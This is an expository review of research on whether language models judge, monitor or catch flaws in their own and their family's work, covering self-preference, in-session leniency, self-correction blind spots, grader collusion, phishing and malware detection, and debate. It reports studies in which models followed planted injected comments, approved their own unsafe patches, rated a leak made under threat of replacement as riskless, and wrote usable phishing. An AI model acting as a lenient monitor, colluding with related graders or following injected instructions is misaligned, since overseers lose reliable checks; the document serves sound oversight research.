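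**Separate comparisons** had more effect. Yang and colleagues had four highly biased judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and took the majority choice as the verdict. But most of the average improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points. This implies that the other three judges' bias fell by only about 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers averaged the results. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes increased the bias.

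Rewriting both answers in one style removes stylistic differences, so its effect also hints at the cause of self-preference. Żatuchin reports that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The rest may come from what the answers claim, which rewriting should leave unchanged. For a detector, rewriting carries an extra risk, because the model doing it might correct a flaw or obscure the evidence of one.

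**Panels** reduce this bias partly by averaging. If one of eight equally weighted judges moves its own answer up by 1.22 places, the answer's average rank rises by only about 0.15 places. Koyama and colleagues' panel of five caption judges, with weights fitted to human ratings, had much less bias than GPT-4o alone. It matched human ratings slightly better on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) but worse on another (59.0 against 61.5). A panel of three beat GPT-4o on both (56.6 and 62.7), with a bias of 0.45, so adding judges didn't always improve the results.

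A panel of judges can still favour a model family if one of the judges belongs to it. When Awuni and colleagues used panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Some of those differences would have come from ordinary disagreement between judges. Leaving out any judge related to the model that wrote the text removes the family preference directly, but it makes the panel smaller and may exclude its best judge.

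None of these remedies addresses a preference that all the judges share. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

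## Does a model go easier on work it believes is its own?

The medical judges were reacting to the text itself, but a model can also learn from the setting of a review that the work is its own. A coding agent that reviews a patch in the same session where it wrote the patch can see that it is the author. A second copy of the agent that receives the patch from a user can only guess the author from the style. If the two copies give different verdicts on the same patch, the difference can't be due to the patch's quality or style.

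Researchers give a model the impression that work is its own in two ways. Some tell the model who wrote the work. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude that another instance of Claude produced a transcript, then asks Claude to grade it. *The Quiet Bundling*, an essay about coding agents, reports a similar test with labels on code. Others put the work in the model's own messages. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as the user's or the model's, and anyone with enough access can insert text that the model never wrote into its messages. Tsui (2025) planted errors this way in *Self-Correction Bench*, and Khullar and colleagues tried both methods.

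"Believes" here means only that the conversation presents the work as the model's own. Who really wrote it is a separate matter, so there are four combinations:

| | Presented as the model's own | Presented as someone else's, or with no author |
|---|---|---|
| **The model wrote it** | Khullar and colleagues: a model rates its patch in the same conversation | Khullar and colleagues: it rates the patch in a new conversation. Tsui: a user shows it its own earlier mistakes |
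| **Someone else wrote it** | Khullar and colleagues: another model's patch appears as its last message. Tsui: its answer contains a planted error. Anthropic: a transcript carries the label "Claude" | The same patches, errors and transcripts, in a user's message or with another model's name |

The preference studies mostly gave judges unlabelled text, and so compared the two cells in the right-hand column. Comparing the cells within a row changes only how the text is presented. *The Quiet Bundling* doesn't say who wrote its code, but it assigned the labels at random, so its test also compares cells within a row.

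### Reviewing a patch in the session that produced it

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly in four settings:

- **Bug fixes.** The model wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness. The projects' own test suites showed which patches worked.
- **Unsafe patches.** The researchers planted comments in the code that posed as notes from a maintainer and asked for something dangerous, such as an insecure database query. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, and the model rated each patch's risk or decided whether to approve it.
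- **Computer use.** The model rated the risk of actions in 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. None of the tested models had chosen these actions.
- **Leaked documents.** In a simulated office, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential files to outsiders.

The researchers compared up to three prompts. In the baseline, a user presented the work in a new conversation. In the "previous-turn" version, the work appeared as the model's last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same-turn" version, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

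Models generally gave the same work better ratings when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction if the patch appeared to be theirs. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the model itself appeared to have leaked it. Reversals toward harsher ratings of a model's own work were five to ten times rarer.

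The same model recognized the danger when the patch arrived in a new conversation, so a shared blind spot can't explain these results. The planted comments could explain part of the fivefold rise. In the same-turn version, the comment is still in view when the model rates its patch. If the reviewer in the new conversation didn't see the comment, it may have persuaded the model both when writing the patch and when rating it. But the gap between the prompts was much smaller when another model had written the patch, so the comments are probably not the whole explanation.

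The computer-use results could overstate the leniency, because the researchers left out cases in which some models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action. Those may have been the cases in which the models were most critical of the action.

### Why tests on borrowed examples miss the problem

The leniency was strongest when the model had actually written what it was rating. In the bug-fix setting, GPT-5 was worse at telling its own working patches from broken ones when it rated them in the same session than in a new conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, presented as if Claude had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That comparison changes both the reviewer and whether the reviewer wrote the patches. But Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate patches from every model, and the leniency was again concentrated where models rated their own.

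Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Even if they place these examples in the monitor's own side of the chat, most of the leniency will be missing, and they may choose a threshold that fails in use. Suppose a monitor blocks any patch that it rates below 5 for correctness. Its ratings of broken patches in the test set follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so it misses about 2% of them. If its ratings of its own broken patches are one point higher, it will miss about 16%. (These numbers are invented.)

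Nobody has established why real authorship matters so much. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing the work acts as a commitment that biases the later judgment, and that models recognize their own answers in some way. Predictability might also contribute, though the experiment didn't test this. A model's own patch is close to what it would write next, so it fits the conversation, while a patch from another source may seem inconsistent with what came before.

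Real authorship also doesn't explain the whole effect, because the models underestimated the risk of the computer-use actions, which none of them had chosen. Results were mixed for essays on ethical questions that the models had not written. The paper's text describes leniency as the more common response, but its ranking of the models shows that only three of the ten were more lenient when an essay appeared as their own, while seven were harsher.

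Asking for a review inside the session takes less compute than starting a new conversation, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the transcript. Khullar and colleagues still recommend moving the transcript and the action to a new context, which avoids the failures they found. They didn't test long sessions with many steps, so it's unclear whether the leniency grows or fades as an agent works for hours.

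### Errors planted in the model's own answer

Tsui studied a related failure, in which a model leaves an error standing in its own answer but corrects the same error when a user makes it. In the simplest case, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" If the model's own answer starts with "The answer is 3," the model may stop there, but if that sentence appears in the user's message, the model explains that the answer is 2.

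The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 maths word problems in which GPT-4.1 planted a reasoning error, and 448 maths solutions with errors that language models had made naturally. Tsui's measure, the self-correction blind spot, is

$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$

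On the word problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the user had made the error and 65.5% of the time when the error was in its own answer. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A blind spot of 100% means the model never recovers from errors in its own answer, and 0% means it recovers from them as often as from the user's. A negative value means it does better on its own errors.

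Because the measure is a ratio, a larger blind spot doesn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's blind spot was 63% on the word problems, where its accuracy fell by 56 points, and 79% on the natural errors, where its accuracy fell by only 30 points. The smaller drop produced the higher ratio because the model had corrected few of the natural errors even when they were in the user's message.

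Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Averaged over the three sets, Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The table below shows how often the open models reached the right answer. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's answer and let the model continue.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
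|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Natural errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

So the models were usually able to fix the error but didn't. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results can't show whether "Wait" would also make models abandon correct answers.

The 64.5% is also not a miss rate for self-review, because nobody asked the model to check its own answer, and it could end its message without giving a verdict. It had to write a reply when the error was in the user's message. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, a user or the original prompt always asked for a rating. Tsui's two versions differ in who seems to be speaking and in whether a new message has begun, so he attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation and makes no claim about authorship.

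### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their training rewards them for reaching the right result. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B allows a direct comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. When its own answer contained the error, it recovered 84.3% of the time with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the recovery rate to 86.8%.

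Khullar and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning did not consistently make Claude Sonnet 4 less lenient when it rated the risk of its own unsafe patches. The two results are compatible if reasoning leads a model to check work it would otherwise have left unchecked, but doesn't make it stricter when it has already been asked to check. This explanation is a guess, since neither study included the other's test.

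The reasoning models in Tsui's study, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, date from 2025. Outsiders may find the test hard to repeat on the newest commercial models because it requires writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model finish it. According to Anthropic, this feature is not generally available to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer Claude model.

### Telling the model who the author is

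Telling a model that it wrote a patch seems to affect its leniency much less than the conversation's layout does. Khullar and colleagues showed models their own insecure patches in a new conversation and said that the model had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten across these conditions, far less than the change when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier message.

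Anthropic runs a version of this test because it uses Claude models to grade other Claude models' behaviour, and favouritism there could amount to collusion. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the fuller account of the method. Anthropic had a small Haiku-class model produce transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included an unacceptable action such as misleading the user or expanding its own permissions. A prompt named either Claude or another company's model as the author, and each grader then scored how safely the agent had behaved. None of the graders had written the transcripts, so they couldn't be recognizing their own work.

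Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude, especially if its instructions also identified it as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably lenient in three of the four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was below 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

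The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a small reversal of this improvement. Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts, all of which showed unacceptable behaviour, 0.1 points higher when told that Claude had produced them. Anthropic describes this as the first clear bias since Claude Opus 4.7. "Clear" here means that the test detected the bias reliably, and the "very marginal" bias of the earlier Opus models could have been just as large. The transcripts also seem to have changed between the two cards, so the figures don't form a precise trend.

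For the invented monitor above, a shift of 0.1 points would raise the miss rate from 2.3% to 2.9%, assuming every rating moves by the same amount. But an average shift of 0.1 could also mean that one transcript in fifty gained five points, which would matter much more if those transcripts were the most harmful ones. Khullar and colleagues saw reversals in individual ratings, so this possibility is worth checking.

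*The Quiet Bundling* found that brand labels caused no meaningful favouritism. The researchers gave 25 pieces of Python code, at five levels of quality, to Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and to GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. Each piece was labelled "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer", or had no label. Claude graded code with the two brand names about equally, while Codex graded code with its own name slightly higher than code with Claude's. Both gave their highest marks to code labelled as written by a human.

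When asked to design evaluation systems for tasks such as contract arbitration, with no list of models to choose from, the same two agents nearly always appointed their own model as the judge. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex usually followed the advice, but Claude in Claude Code still appointed itself 92% of the time. The same Claude model did so only 7% of the time when the researchers used it directly, without Claude Code's built-in instructions. The researchers suspect that these instructions reinforce the model's identity as Claude and make it more likely to prefer Claude.

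Reminders of identity may therefore affect which model is chosen as judge more than they affect the grades. Both agents also ran inside their companies' software in the grading test, and the brand labels still made little difference. A developer who lets a coding agent set up its own review process could easily end up with a reviewer from the same family without deciding to.

### Would an unlabelled sibling be lenient too?

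A developer could give the patch to a different model from the same family, in a new conversation and without naming the author. Whether that reviewer is lenient depends on what causes the effects above.

A model may go easier on its own work because developers train it to stay consistent with what it has already said. An assistant that has just delivered a patch would contradict itself by calling the patch dangerous. This explanation fits the strong effect of layout and the weak effect of labels. It also predicts that a sibling model won't be lenient when a user gives it the patch, because the sibling has no earlier statement to contradict.

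The prediction changes if the sibling takes over the original session, for example when the developer switches to a cheaper model halfway through. The patch would then appear as the sibling's own earlier message. The grids by Khullar and colleagues included siblings such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and the leniency was still concentrated in models' ratings of their own work. So the sibling would probably be less lenient than the model that wrote the patch, though perhaps not completely neutral.

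Tsui traces the blind spot to training data in which assistants rarely correct themselves. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. The typical example had none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning text. When he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Part of this came from the model getting worse at correcting users, which also lowers the ratio used to measure the blind spot. On the trivial questions, its accuracy on users' errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on errors in its own answer rose from 13.6% to 61.9%, so most of the improvement came from the model getting better at correcting itself.

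A lack of such examples would make models bad at interrupting themselves, regardless of who had written the text so far. A sibling that starts a new message doesn't have to interrupt itself, so it should correct the error as readily as any other reviewer of equal ability. But this explanation can't account for Khullar and colleagues' results, which depended heavily on who had written the patch.

Models could also be lenient because they detect cues that the work is theirs or their family's. Tsui found evidence of such a cue inside two small models. He recorded a model's internal activations at the end of each error, with the error placed once in the user's message and once in the model's own answer, and calculated the average difference. Subtracting this difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed errors in its own answers raised its success rate on the word problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%.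 A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore represents whose message it is reading, and that representation affects whether it corrects the error.

An unlabelled patch in a user's message lacks this cue, so the sibling would have to recognize its family's style. The detection experiments suggest that most models do this poorly. If models get better at it, a developer would have to hide the style as well as the name.

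All three explanations predict that an unlabelled sibling in a new conversation will show little of this leniency, but they don't predict that it will catch the flaw. Like the medical judges, the sibling may share the writer's style and views, which a new conversation doesn't change.

Tsui also collected mistakes that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had made them. Even then, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of those successes may have been luck, since a second attempt at a failed problem sometimes works. Larger models might do better, and so might models asked only to find the error, which is easier than solving the whole problem.

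## Can a model catch the malware, phishing and insecure code its own family writes?

Moving a patch to a new conversation removes the sign that the model wrote it, but the reviewer still has to find the flaw. Insecure code offers the most direct test, because researchers have given flawed programs back to the models that wrote them. Experiments on phishing and malware usually vary only the writer or only the detector, so they reveal less about how sharing a model family affects detection.

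### Returning insecure code to its writer

To prove a flaw, the tool used by Blain and Noiseux starts from a risky line, such as the unchecked memory reservation in the opening example. It then asks a solver for a count of numbers, n, that satisfies

$4n \bmod 2^{32} < n$

Any such n, for example 2³⁰ + 1, makes a machine with 32-bit sizes reserve too little memory. Blain and Noiseux also built working tests for seven flaws of various kinds. Six produced the predicted fault, and the Python version they used blocked the seventh.

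The tool proved a flaw in only 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 programs it flagged in the main experiment. The others matched a pattern that is often dangerous. The self-review test used only programs with proven flaws, drawn from a smaller set of 250 that five models wrote by answering 50 requests each. The tool flagged 162 of the 250 and proved flaws in 90, but a technical failure excluded one of the 90 from the test. Blain and Noiseux also repeated the 50 requests, adding an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against overflow.

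| Model | Vulnerable programs | Vulnerable programs with the security instruction | Own proven flaws caught in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |

The instruction only cut the number of vulnerable programs from 162 to 152, and code that reserves memory was about as unsafe as before. Yet when the same models had to review their finished code, they called 70 of the 89 programs vulnerable. So a model that leaves out a safeguard can usually recognize the problem when reviewing the code, but it doesn't apply that ability while writing.

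Blain and Noiseux express this gap by comparing the 78.7% of flaws caught in review with the 55.8% of programs that were vulnerable in the main experiment. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of flawed programs and the second is a share of all programs, and they come from different sets of requests and partly different models.

The 78.7% could be too high or too low. Apart from the lack of safe programs in the test, it could be too high because Blain and Noiseux counted a program as caught when the model that wrote it identified it as vulnerable. A model could therefore get credit for complaining about something other than the proven flaw. The figure could be too low because the proof for the memory flaw assumes 32-bit sizes. On a 64-bit machine, the multiplication doesn't wrap around at 2³⁰ + 1, so a reviewer that assumed modern hardware could pass the line with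 some justification and still be marked as missing the flaw.

The ranking of the models is also weak evidence that some catch their own flaws better than others. If all five were equally good at it, chance alone would produce a spread at least as wide as the one in the table about one time in nine.

Whatever the exact rate, self-review did much better than the usual automated checks. Six standard code-scanning tools together flagged only two of the 90 programs with proven flaws, and in both cases the flag was for a different unsafe function in the same code. This comparison favours the solver, because the 90 programs are the ones in which it proved a flaw. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the analysis tool. But the comparison doesn't obviously favour the language models, which had no access to the solver. For a team whose only other option is an ordinary scanner, a review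 by the model that wrote the code is probably worth having.

### Were the 19 misses due to kinship?

The five models reviewed only their own programs, so we can't tell whether another model would have caught the 19 flaws they missed. Even a crossed test, with all five models reviewing all 89 programs, might be too small to show a difference. It would produce 89 reviews of a model's own code and 356 of other models' code. At a miss rate of around 21%, the two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If each check misses a fifth of all flaws, the correlations reported earlier for related and unrelated models imply a difference of at most about 11 points, and usually much less. A convincing test would therefore need several times as many programs.

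An outside reviewer may also come from a family that tends to write the same flaws. All seven models in the main experiment left out the overflow check, which Blain and Noiseux attribute to the large amount of C code on the internet that also lacks it. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* reports a similar overlap in everyday office scripts. Of the 17 types of flaw that Claude Code found, nine appeared in scripts from all three of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The three models' similar flaw totals are weaker evidence of this, because the prompt told Claude Code to list at most five flaws per script. It listed 45 in nine scripts, so it reached the limit every time.

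### Why can a model recognize harm that it produces?

For accidental flaws, the reason may be that a request for a security review prompts the model to look for an attacker's input, while a request for a function doesn't. If that were the full explanation, however, the security instruction should have helped more than it did. Perhaps it is also easier to check an existing line than to apply a general warning while writing one.

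Deliberate harm is different because the model may recognize what it is producing as harmful from the start. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether producing harmful content and recognizing it depend on the same weights. They tried to remove the ability to produce harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models without changing anything else.

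To choose which weights to remove, they took harmful answers that the model had given once its refusals were out of the way. For each answer, let the loss $L$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Each weight $w$ then gets the score

$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$

Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by about $-I(w)$. If $w$ is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, the score $I(w)$ is −0.01, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer about 1% less probable. The researchers averaged each weight's score over many harmful answers and selected the weights with the most negative averages. Of these, they kept any that also mattered for harmless tasks and set the rest to zero.

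The researchers removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's eight billion. The models then produced far less harmful material, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. They could still mostly tell harmful from harmless examples, explain why something was dangerous and refuse a harmful request. Removing a similar set of randomly chosen weights didn't have this effect. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge the same way, they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities.

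The pruned models became more cautious and sometimes refused even to explain or classify harmful material, so Orgad and colleagues had to bypass the refusals to show that the models could still do both. Retraining on harmful examples restored most of the lost ability, which suggests that the models still had the knowledge and had lost only the means of using it.

It may be possible to build a detector that understands harm but can't easily produce it. Orgad and colleagues consider this feasible in principle, though they don't offer their method as a finished defence. If this works, a developer could build a detector from the attacker's own base model without deploying a second potential attacker.

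However, they didn't ask the models to detect attacks written by the same model or another model in the same family. They also showed only that the removed weights are necessary for producing harm, not that they are the whole mechanism. The result probably doesn't explain the missing overflow checks, since the models wrote those programs in answer to ordinary requests that there was no reason to refuse.

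### Models that recognize phishing requests and fulfil them

Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords, money or other valuable information. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla, 2026) compared how well open models recognize requests for phishing with how often they carry them out. Its dataset has 70,015 requests, about half of them harmless, across four channels (web pages, emails, text messages and phone scripts). Five models labelled every request as phishing or harmless. The researchers then gave eight models, including those five, 800 requests for phishing and counted how often the result was ready to use. The last column below averages the four channels.

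| Model | Phishing requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Usable phishing written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 0.8% | 20.7% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.1% | 6.4% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.0% | 5.4% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 26.0% | 15% |

Phi-3 missed the fewest phishing requests but also wrote the most phishing. If the 800 requests were typical of the rest, it must have fulfilled at least 85% of them even though it could recognize them as phishing. Llama 3.1 recognized the requests about equally well and fulfilled far fewer. So we can't judge how well a model would screen requests by how readily it fulfills them.

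The miss rates are probably too low. The five models' own majority vote decided most of the labels, so if three of them mistook a phishing request for a harmless one, the dataset recorded it as harmless. Their instructions also told them to answer "phishing" whenever they were unsure, which trades misses for false alarms. But these problems would have to be enormous to close a gap between 1% and 86%. (The paper's most striking figure, a 98.5% success rate for phone scripts, belongs to Vicuna 13B, whose ability to recognize phishing requests the researchers didn't measure.)

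A company that runs a chatbot could use this ability by having a second copy of the model screen each request before the first one answers. But a mail filter receives only the finished message, which might look like a routine account notice even if someone openly asked the model for a scam.

### Which models catch phishing written by GPT-4o?

*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on finished messages. GPT-4o reworded two sets of 400 phishing emails, and five models then tried to tell the emails from legitimate ones. The five included GPT-4o, which was therefore checking its own rewording, and GPT-3.5, from the same developer. The table shows how many of the 800 phishing emails each model missed before the rewording and in the harder of two reworded versions.

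| Detector | Original emails missed | Reworded emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 (0.8%) | 82 (10.3%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 18 (2.3%) | 83 (10.4%) |
| Llama 3 | 7 (0.9%) | 87 (10.9%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 (4.0%) | 141 (17.6%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25 (3.1%) | 213 (26.6%) |

(These are the raw counts of misses. The paper's "recall" figures are unreliable because its tables appear to swap the columns for correctly sorted phishing and legitimate emails.)

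GPT-4o caught the emails it had reworded about as well as Claude and Llama did. In the easier version, Llama missed 49 emails and GPT-4o missed 59. GPT-3.5 did worse than Claude and Llama, but it had also done worse on the original emails. Being from the same family as the attacker doesn't appear to have given either GPT model a large advantage or disadvantage.

There could still be a smaller effect in the table, but whether we see one depends on how we allow for each detector's general ability. When GPT-4o reworded the phishing emails, its own miss rate rose by 9.5 points, less than any other detector's except Claude's. But its odds of missing an email were multiplied by about 15, more than any other detector's, because it had missed so few of the originals.

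Testing the same detectors on emails from a second model would help settle this. Afane and colleagues also had Llama 3 reword emails, but they used those emails to train simpler classifiers, not to test the chatbots. Training on emails reworded by language models raised the accuracy of three such classifiers on reworded phishing by 10% to 13%. So defenders can benefit from an attacker's tools without using a language model as the detector.

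### The writer matters even without kinship

In the review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ten existing phishing detectors on text from many sources. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Nine of the ten scored lower on text written by language models than on text written by humans. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. However, the human and machine texts came from different datasets, so the drop could partly reflect differences in subject or format.

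Chen and colleagues also compared phishing from six language models that had followed the same procedure, which is a fairer test of the writing model's influence. SecureNet scored 0.64 on Llama's phishing and only 0.19 on Claude's. PhishingV3, the best of the commercial and open-source filters, scored about the same on both (0.47 and 0.50) but only 0.05 on DeepSeek's.

This benchmark shows that a detector can be unusually weak against a particular writer for reasons that may not involve a shared family, though it doesn't compare related pairs with unrelated ones. If a single study found that a Claude detector was bad at catching Claude's phishing, we couldn't conclude that the shared family was the cause. The result would have to recur across several families.

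### Phishing, or just written by a model?

A detector of AI-written text can be a poor detector of phishing, because people also use AI to write legitimate emails. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing, and that a model helped to write 83 of the phishing emails and 30% of the 9,900 legitimate ones. (Apart from the 83, these numbers are invented.) A perfect detector of AI writing would flag the 83 phishing emails along with 2,970 legitimate ones, and it would miss the 17 phishing emails that people wrote themselves.

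The same confusion can affect an experiment. In the dataset by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing requests for web pages, emails and text messages, while Grok wrote the harmless requests for every channel. The best of the small classifiers trained on this dataset was 98.3% accurate on its held-out requests. Some of that accuracy could come from distinguishing GPT-4o mini's style from Grok's. The researchers could check this by having both models write both kinds of request.

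Some traditional signs of phishing also become less useful when models write ordinary mail as well. Chen and colleagues scored texts on 21 combinations of persuasive tactics, such as appeals to authority paired with claims of scarcity. In human writing, phishing scored higher than harmless text on all the combinations they reported, but in text by language models it scored higher on only two and lower on twelve. The models had made phishing more persuasive, but on most combinations they had raised the scores of harmless text even more. A detector that relies on persuasive language may therefore react to the model's style.

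Code also raises two questions, whether a model wrote it and whether it is dangerous. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) compares eight language models as judges of the first, which doesn't show whether they would notice dangerous code.

Still, knowing that a particular model wrote a message can help when the developer controls that model. According to Chen and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (2025) modified Llama and Qwen models to add a hidden tag to their output when a request shows signs of phishing. A filter that knows the tag can then block the message before delivery. This works only for messages from the modified models, so it can't protect a mail server from phishing messages that come from other sources.

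### Malware written by language models

The malware studies mostly use language models to write malware and other kinds of software to detect it. *MalGEN* (2025) tested malicious programs written by several language models against more than 75 antivirus engines. Between 43% and 48% of the samples got past every engine, depending on the model that wrote them, so the choice of model made little difference. New malware written by people can also escape antivirus software at first, so we can't attribute the low detection rate to model authorship alone.

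*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) found that traditional signatures, which match fixed patterns in a file, remained effective against families of malware variants produced by language models. The variants differed in many details but shared recognizable parts.

Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026), in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, found much larger differences between the models that rewrote the code. Their detector is a small neural network that labels Android apps as harmless or as one of several types of malware. It labeled 94.7% of ordinary test apps correctly. Its accuracy was 87% on 100 apps rewritten by Google's Gemma 4 and 34% on 100 apps rewritten by Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

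The 66% figure for Phi's versions counts the detector as wrong even when it put a malicious app under the wrong type of malware. A malware filter would still have blocked that app, so the share that would have got past one may be lower. The researchers never compiled or ran the rewritten code. Phi-4-mini is a small model, and some of its versions may no longer have worked as malware, in which case the detector was partly failing to identify damaged programs.

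The researchers then used a third model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to produce extra variants for training the detector. The most successful version of this training raised accuracy from 34% to 44% on Phi's apps and from 87% to 95% on Gemma's. Training on variants from one family can therefore improve detection of attacks from another, although the detector regained less than half of the accuracy it had lost on Phi's apps.

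Tran and colleagues also trained detectors on variants by Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4, but they report those detectors' scores only on a different set of real malware, so it is unclear whether variants from Phi itself would have helped more. On that set, the choice of training model mattered little, with accuracies between 62.0% and 64.6% for the most successful method. Testing the same detectors on the apps that Phi and Gemma had rewritten would show whether training on the attacker's own family helps.

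None of these malware studies has several language models write malware and then tests several models, including members of the same families, on all of it. A 2025 review, Jelodar, Bai and colleagues' *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*, likewise treats writing malware and detecting it as separate uses of language models. These sources therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a model is better or worse at catching its own family's malware. The results on accidental flaws can't fill that gap, because a model that overlooks a careless multiplication in its own code might still easily notice a password stealer it wrote.

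*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* raises the problem of private copies for any model-based defence against malware, and this problem also applies when the detector is the attacker's own model.

Afane and colleagues name JPMorgan Chase and NTT Security Holdings as companies that already use language models to detect phishing, so a real attack could plausibly have one company's models on both sides. But none of these studies documents such an attack, and the industry figure of 82.6% doesn't identify the models that wrote the emails. To find out how often detectors check output from their own model family, investigators would have to record both the attacker's model and the detector's.

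## Does debate or critique between copies of a model expose its errors?

Blain and Noiseux returned insecure programs to the models that had written them. Each model reviewed its code once, with no reward or penalty for what it found. In debate, a model does have a reason to look for flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, with a reward only for the winner. Both systems can be copies of one model, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

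### The debate game

The basic version has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game "zero-sum".

Suppose two debaters are arguing about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought about passports, but each debater had a reason to mention the fact that hurt the other's case.

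Irving and colleagues meant the game as a way of training models. A developer would run many debates, adjust the weights towards the moves that won, and then let the trained model answer questions alone. They hoped this would make the model honest, on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". (Many later studies hold debates between finished models instead, to help a judge check an answer.)

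A debate can settle questions that are too big for the judge to check alone. Suppose a debater claims to have counted the primes among the first million or so numbers, and the judge only has time to test one number. The debater must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits it again, and after 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, meaning any problem that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

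In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that arguing for the correct answer still brings the larger expected reward when the debaters also have limited computing time, provided the problem has a suitable set of debate rules. But both results are about the best possible strategy, which a given model may not know. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half is wrong, and a copy that makes the same counting mistake would accept both halves.

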